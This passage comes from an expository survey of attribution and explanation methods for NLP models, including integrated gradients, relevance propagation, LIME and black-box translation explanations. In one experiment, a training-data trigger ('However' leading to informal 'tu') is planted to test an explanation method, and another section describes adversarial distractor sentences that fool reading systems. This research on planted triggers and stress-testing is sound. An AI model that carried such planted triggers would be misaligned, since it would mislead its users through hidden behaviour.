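| Relevance, all to the signal | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99.3 |
| Relevance, in proportion | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15.0 |
| Relevance, half each | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42.3 |
| Setting each input to zero | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4 |

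Setting inputs to zero worked almost perfectly on addition but failed on subtraction. The researchers suspected that the networks produced odd results when one marked number was missing because there had always been two in training. If they are right, the method at the top of the scale in their deletion test is unreliable. Passing the subtraction test is only a minimum requirement, since gradient times input passed it easily but did much worse than relevance propagation on film reviews.

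Feng and colleagues (2018) found a more troubling effect of deleting words. In a method now known as input reduction, they repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score, as long as the prediction stayed the same. The network often still gave its original answer when the few words left made no sense to a person. The scores therefore failed to measure importance, if importance means what a person would need to reach the answer.

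One reply is that the scores may have described the network correctly. A classifier trained only on whole sentences has not been trained to become uncertain when most of the words are missing, and it may need only the few that remain. On this view, input reduction reveals a defect in the network. But input reduction also weakens the deletion tests, because a prediction that stays the same after nearly every word is removed is poor evidence that those words had no effect on the prediction for the full sentence.

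Researchers can also test scores without deleting anything. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) uses the subject-verb agreement task of Linzen and colleagues. A good method should give its highest score to the subject, or at least to a noun with the predicted grammatical number. This test uses real sentences, but it assumes that the network relies on such a noun, and networks sometimes use other clues.

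### Integrated gradients

Because attribution methods are hard to test, Sundararajan and colleagues at Google wrote down properties that any such method should have. One is that if an input differs from a reference input in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients lack this property. For example, suppose a function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the reference is x = 0 and the input is x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero.

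Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, much as Marks and colleagues later did between two values of a feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to this change, a property called completeness:

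Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

In practice, a program adds up the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the line. For text, the researchers used a baseline in which every word vector is zero. They applied the method to a network that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. The phrase "total number" was evidence for a numerical answer, which makes sense, but "charles" was evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which looks like an accident of the training data.

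The method still requires a choice, in this case of the baseline. If the baseline is zero for both the gate of 0.1 and the signal of 2, the method gives each of them 0.1. If the baseline keeps the gate at 0.1 and sets only the signal to zero, the signal gets the full 0.2, as it does under the rule of Arras and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that a series of zero vectors is not a real text, but defended this baseline on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

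They also objected that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks whose outputs are always the same. Integrated gradients can't do this, because the slopes depend only on the outputs. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know which words influenced a verdict. But the two invented film-review networks at the start of this account gave the same verdicts by different steps, and someone who wants to know how each one reached its verdict would need a method that can tell them apart.

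The properties did not single out one method as firmly as the researchers had hoped. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies. Even in 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave a case that their principles did not settle, and called the choice of method there "somewhat subjective". If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the first input. A rival method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. Arras and colleagues cite two comparisons on recurrent networks in which integrated gradients did worse than methods designed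 with LSTMs in mind.

### From words to phrases, and to translation

The scores so far explain one prediction at a time. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used them to summarise what an LSTM had learned in general. They exploited the fact that a memory cell is a running sum. After the last word T, the part of the cell that word k supplied is

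eₖ = (fₖ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ f_T) ⊙ iₖ ⊙ gₖ

This is what the input gate let in at word k, reduced by every later forget gate. If a word adds 0.5 to a cell and the next three forget gates are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, about 0.04 is left at the end. Their first version had measured only how much the cell changed at each word, so it often gave high scores to words whose contribution the network later discarded. Both versions treat the gates as given, so a word gets no credit for closing a forget gate. Arras and colleagues use a similar convention.

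Murdoch and Szlam then searched for phrases of one to five words that consistently favoured one class. They found "worst customer service ever" and "never go back there" in Yelp reviews. To check the phrases, they built a classifier that goes down the list from the strongest phrase and returns the class of the first one it finds in the text. The last column of the table is for a network that answered questions about films using Wikipedia articles.

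| Classifier | Yelp (%) | Stanford sentences (%) | Film questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases, with later forget gates | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases, from changes in the cell | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases, from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The phrases from gradients did worst throughout, which agrees with the deletion tests. But the figures measure how often the phrases predict the correct sentiment, not how often they match the LSTM's prediction. A standard classifier based on word counts scored 82.6 per cent on the Stanford sentences, more than any of the phrase lists. A list of phrases can therefore be fairly accurate just because sentiment is easy to recognise, so this test can't show that the LSTM works by recognising the same phrases.

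Ding and colleagues (2017) applied relevance propagation to translation networks with attention. They calculated how much each source word, and each word already translated, contributed to the network's hidden states, and used the resulting maps to analyse translation errors. Such maps can capture influence that attention weights miss, because a source word can also affect the translation through the recurrent states. Arras and colleagues point out that Ding's group checked the maps only by eye. Ding's group also used the proportional rule for products, whose scores were almost unrelated to the right answers in the subtraction test. That test used tiny LSTMs, so it doesn't prove the translation maps wrong, but they would need checking with another rule.

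### What the scores cannot establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some questions cannot be answered with any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of its scores for each network.

For example, two networks might each take a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. As x increases from 0 to 2, network A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while network B's rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 1.5 and then falls to 1. Under completeness, x must get a score of 1 in both. But if these trends continue, raising x slightly above 2 would increase A's output and lower B's. By the theorem, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some network has both. A test that uses only the scores to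 infer the effect of a small change may therefore be no better than guessing.

This result shows that a network can behave like B, but it doesn't show how often trained networks do. The paper concedes that any summary of a network will be the same for some networks that differ. Completeness still has a clear meaning when the question is how the output at this input differs from the output at the baseline. The practical lesson is to use the scores only for questions they can answer. To find out what happens when "good" becomes "great", a researcher can change the word and run the network again.

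*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking of strongly correlated inputs, such as two words that nearly always occur together, can be right for every model. Equally accurate models may rely on either word, so a ranking meant to hold across models has to leave such inputs unranked. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The result limits claims about which words matter for a task, but someone explaining a single trained network doesn't need a ranking that holds for others.

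### Attribution in transformers

Relevance propagation has outlasted the LSTM, but its rules had to change. Attention multiplies weights by vectors, and a transformer computes both from the input, so the rules must again specify how to divide relevance between the two factors of a product. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, to reduce false statements by models that handle both images and text. It uses relevance rather than gradients because gradients can shrink or explode on the way back, like the error signal in a plain recurrent network, whereas the total relevance stays the same.

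In practice the total is only roughly constant. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) notes that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation, but uses it because its scores reflect the model's behaviour better than those of other methods. To study language models' errors on realistic tests, the paper traces back the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, instead of the score of one. If a word in the prompt raises the scores of the wrong answer and the right one equally, the method doesn't count it as a cause of the error. The method also assigns relevance to the hidden states in between, which produces a graph somewhat like those Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude, but with hidden states in place of features.

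Two papers from 2025 address gaps in the method. *Revisiting LRP* calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" for transformers, since a transformer's output depends on a word's position as well as the word itself. *Always Keep Your Promises* removes the need to write new rules for each network design. It passes relevance back through the record of elementary operations that training software already keeps to compute gradients, and it processes each operation only after all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

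Some recent work examines the model's internals as well as the input words. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients one layer at a time to follow how information flows within a transformer's layers, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes a language model's output to its internal representations and weights.

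## Explaining a translation system from its inputs and outputs

Gradients and relevance propagation require a network's weights, which companies that sell translation online rarely publish. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) describes a method that needs only a system's inputs and outputs. It runs many variations of a sentence through the system and uses the outputs to estimate which input words each output word depended on. The method works for anything that turns text into text, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tried it on a human translator.

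### LIME, a method for classifiers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already explained classifiers in a similar way. Their method, LIME, deletes random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on each altered text z, and records the probability f(z) of a class. It then fits a linear model g, which has a weight for each word, by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

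The factor π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original text, so g has to match the classifier mainly on texts close to the original. The explanation is a short list of words with their weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly, but for one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

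LIME explains a single number, but a translation is a series of words, each of which may depend on different parts of the source sentence. LIME also deletes words at random, which produces the same unnatural sentences that make erasure tests hard to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore needed a new form of explanation and a new way to vary a sentence.

### From variations to groups of linked words

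They produced the variations with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a range of nearby vectors and can turn any of them back into a sentence. Training makes nearby vectors produce similar sentences, so drawing several vectors at random from that range gives several variations on the original.

A setting controls how far the vectors may fall from the centre of the range. The variations on "Students said they looked forward to his class" run from "Students said they looked around to his class" to "What having they: visit to his language?" Milder variations, such as "Students know they looked forward to his meal", are often odd too, so the autoencoder only partly solves the problem of unnatural input.

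The system translates every variation. For each word yⱼ of the original translation, a logistic regression then predicts whether that word appears in the new translation:

P(yⱼ appears) = σ(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + …)

Here φᵢ is 1 if the i-th word of the original sentence is still in the variation and 0 otherwise. The coefficient θᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between input word i and output word j.

Take the French word "danseuse" (a female dancer) in a translation of "This dancer is charming", with invented coefficients of −2 for "this", 2 for "dancer", −1 for "is" and 2 for "charming". With all four words, the sum is 1 and the probability of "danseuse" is 0.73. Replacing "charming" with another adjective lowers the probability to 0.27, and removing "dancer" as well lowers it to 0.05.

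The regression is Bayesian. It starts from a prior guess for each coefficient, updates the guess with the data, and gives an interval around the result. If "this" survives in 98 of 100 variations, there is little data on what happens without it, so its interval stays wide. The prior guess is the same positive number for every pair of input and output words, so an input word that almost never varies keeps a positive link to every output word.

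The result is a graph that links every input word to every output word, which is too dense to read. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola split it into groups by cutting the links that cost least in total:

cost = sum of θᵢⱼ over the cut links + the Γ largest uncertainties among them

The uncertainty of a link is half the width of its interval, and Γ sets how many of the cut links the program counts at the top of their intervals. Suppose one split cuts a link of 1.0 ± 0.1 and another cuts a link of 0.8 ± 0.6. On the estimates alone, the second split is better because it cuts the weaker link. With Γ set to 1, the links count as 1.1 and 1.4, so the program chooses the first split and keeps together two words whose link may be strong. Groups with only weak links to the rest of the sentence count as the most important explanations.

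### Pronunciation, where the links are known

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested the method on a pronouncing dictionary, which converts a word's letters into its sounds, so that "vowels" becomes "V AW1 AH0 L Z". They marked by hand which letters produce which sounds in 100 words and compared these links with the ones the method found.

The method's alignment error rate was only ten points higher than that of a program designed for alignment and trained on the full dictionary of about 130,000 words. The method achieved this with splits of the graph that took uncertainty into account. The researchers also tried two standard ways of splitting the graph, which ignore uncertainty.

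The variations in this test came from a dictionary rather than the autoencoder. Each differed from the original word by at most two edits, such as adding or replacing a letter. The test therefore supports the regression and the splitting, but gives no evidence about explanations based on the autoencoder's strange sentences.

### Translators and gendered words

In the next experiment, Microsoft's online service, a neural network with attention, and a native German speaker all translated 100 variations of each English sentence into German. Their translations of the sentence about students all differed, but the method found much the same two groups of words for each translator.

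The links were stronger for the human translator. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that the human's translations were more coherent, perhaps because a person remembers the previous sentences. The instructions may also have contributed, since the translator had to go word by word whenever a variation made no direct sense, which creates strong links between single words.

The researchers tested whether their method could find a known fault by planting one in a network's training data. They added "However" to the start of the English in about 6,000 English-French sentence pairs whose French used informal forms such as "tu" ("you"). They then trained the network on these pairs and a million ordinary ones that didn't contain the word. The network used "tu" when it translated "However, you might think this is good", and the researchers' method showed a strong link from "however" to "tu". When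 "However" was removed, the network switched to the formal "vous". This is the best evidence for the method on translation, but it is only one published example.

They then gave Microsoft's service English sentences that don't specify a person's gender, though the French translation must. It tended to use the masculine for doctors, professors and people described as "smart" or "talented", and the feminine for dancers and nurses described as charming or compassionate. In a sentence about a charming dancer, the method linked "charming" to "danseuse". According to MIT News' *How neural networks think*, the adjective influenced that word as much as "dancer" did. Nothing in French grammar requires this, because the adjective takes its gender from the noun. In a plural sentence that required no choice of gender, the links between distant words were much weaker.

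The links suggest where the choice of gender comes from, but the researchers did not count how often changing the adjective changed the gender. They could have measured this directly, without a regression, by keeping "dancer" and trying fifty adjectives.

### A dialogue system with stock answers

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also trained a deliberately mediocre dialogue system on about 14 million pairs of lines from films. Some of its answers seemed sensible, such as "I don't know" in reply to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" According to their method, only "What" and "you" had much influence on this reply, and the attention weights showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the system had probably memorised a connection between question words and stock replies.

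MIT News reported that the system gave this reply to any sentence that began with a question word. The published analysis covers only one such sentence, so the broader claim is a prediction, which anyone with access to the system could test by asking it a few dozen questions that begin with "what" or "who".

### In what sense the links are causal

The word "causal" in the title fits the system as a whole. The researchers chose the inputs, and an automatic translator received nothing else, so changes in its output must have come from changes in the input. The human translator is an exception, because earlier sentences may have influenced later translations.

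The claim is weaker for a link between two particular words, because the autoencoder often changes several words at once. If "his" and "class" always change together, the regression cannot separate their effects. It also does not account for what replaced a word. When "cities" replaces "class", the new plural may alter other words in the German sentence, but the regression attributes the change to the loss of "class". A real experiment on one word would hold the others fixed and try many replacements.

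The links also describe the system's behaviour only around one sentence, within the range of variations that the autoencoder generates. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not report how their explanations change when the variations differ more from the original sentence. LIME has the same weakness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in its explanations, and later researchers have tried to make them more stable by changing how the altered texts are sampled and weighted.

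Even a perfectly measured link between an input word and an output word doesn't show how the system got from one to the other. Microsoft's service might encode "charming" as feminine when it processes the English sentence. Or it might encode the sentence as gender-neutral and produce "danseuse" because "danseuse charmante" is a common phrase in French. Both would produce the same link, but the fault would be in processing the English in the first case and in generating the French in the second. Belinkov and Glass point out more generally that explanations in terms of input segments reveal little about a network's internal computations.

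### Sentences that distract a reading system

Small variations in the input show which changes a system responds to. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) looked instead for changes in meaning that a system ignores. They used SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

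For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then combined the altered question with a made-up answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." People corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. This left up to five sentences per question, and the main test used the one that lowered the system's score most.

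The table gives average F1 scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match the correct ones.

| Text added to the paragraph | Four systems | Sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| The most harmful sentence | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| One sentence chosen at random | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| Ten words found by search | 6.7 | – | – |
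| Ten words found by search, common words only | 46.1 | – | – |

Adding one randomly chosen sentence gives the fairest comparison between people and the systems. Picking the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score, because people sometimes make mistakes that have nothing to do with the added text. On this test, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost about 29.

When the four systems went wrong on the most harmful sentence, they took 96.6 per cent of their answers from it. They evidently looked for a passage that shared words with the question and took a phrase of a suitable type from it, without distinguishing "NBC" from "ABC". The results for one of the best systems support this account, because it did better when the true passage also matched the question closely. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5 per cent shared a run of four words with the original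 paragraph, compared with 21.0 per cent of those it got wrong.

But ten common words were enough to cut the score to 46.1, so shared words are not the only cue. The search that found these strings tried thousands of combinations on the system under attack, and the strings probably exploited quirks of that system. Strings that reduced one system's score to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61. The grammatical sentences worked almost as well on systems they had not been selected for, which suggests that the systems shared the weakness they exploited.

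Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with distracting sentences added. Its score on the most harmful sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they used different false answers and moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start. The system seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers, so the higher score didn't show that it had become better at reading.

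### Perturbing large language models

Researchers still explain large language models by changing the input, but they usually simplify the output first. Instead of predicting each output word separately, *ContextCite* (2024) keeps the original response, or one sentence of it, and measures how probable it remains when parts of the supplied text are missing. It removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results:

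log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the original response, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still in the text. An L1 penalty sets most of the weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that the method can need fewer runs than there are sentences, because a response usually depends on only a few of them. The method needs the model's probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply.

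The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Using 5,000 altered texts, LIME could explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but each run of a large model over a long document takes far more computation. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a paper on models that handle images and text, calls such methods impractical for long, free-form outputs because the number of runs grows with the length of the sequence.

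Working from large pieces to small ones can save runs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduced a framework for this, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied it to SQuAD answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The program scored the sentences of the paragraph first, then the words of the top sentence. If every piece took one run, a paragraph of 20 sentences with 25 words each would need 45 runs instead of 500. But a decisive word in the second-ranked sentence would get no score. *AttriBoT* (2024) also trades faithfulness for speed when it uses a smaller model as a stand-in or keeps fewer groups of sentences.

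Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid most of the model runs by training a small network on the model's prompts and responses. The network then estimates which sentences of a new prompt mattered, with no further runs of the model. They correctly describe the result as observational rather than causal, because they don't change the prompt to see what happens.

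Unnatural inputs also remain a problem. *Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to a model's input instead of deleting words. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps left by deleted words and leave the other words unchanged. They object to the free paraphrases used by a rival method, LLiMe, because a paraphrase changes vocabulary, grammar and tone together. They explained 150 decisions by BERT classifiers and compared the importance scores for each word with the words that people had marked as important. On their measure of agreement, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

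| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, deleting words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe, free paraphrase | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM, filling gaps | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues blame LIME's low scores on broken text, but noise from broken text should push a score towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on the ungrammatical sentences and 0.664 on the posts, both better than LIME-LLM. Something in the comparison, such as the sign of the scores, may therefore have lowered LIME's results.

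LIME-LLM's own scores may also be too high. For half the variations, the researchers told Claude to choose words that would change the classifier's decision, and these variations tended to remove words that already seemed important, such as strong sentiment words. LIME-LLM's agreement with people may therefore partly reflect which words Claude considers important, rather than which words affect the classifier's decision.

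Explanation methods can disagree widely about text written by large models. Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write short biographies from lists of facts and asked several methods which fact mattered most for a given sentence. The fact chosen by a version of LIME was among the top two under one-at-a-time deletion in 76 per cent of cases. This agreement is unsurprising, because both methods measure how far the sentence's probability falls when facts are missing. The fact that one-at-a-time deletion ranked first was among the top two under a method based on attention weights in only 13 per cent of cases. There is no list of correct answers for such text, so researchers can't tell from these figures which method is right. They could test the methods against at least one known answer by training a model with a planted association, like the one between "However" and "tu".
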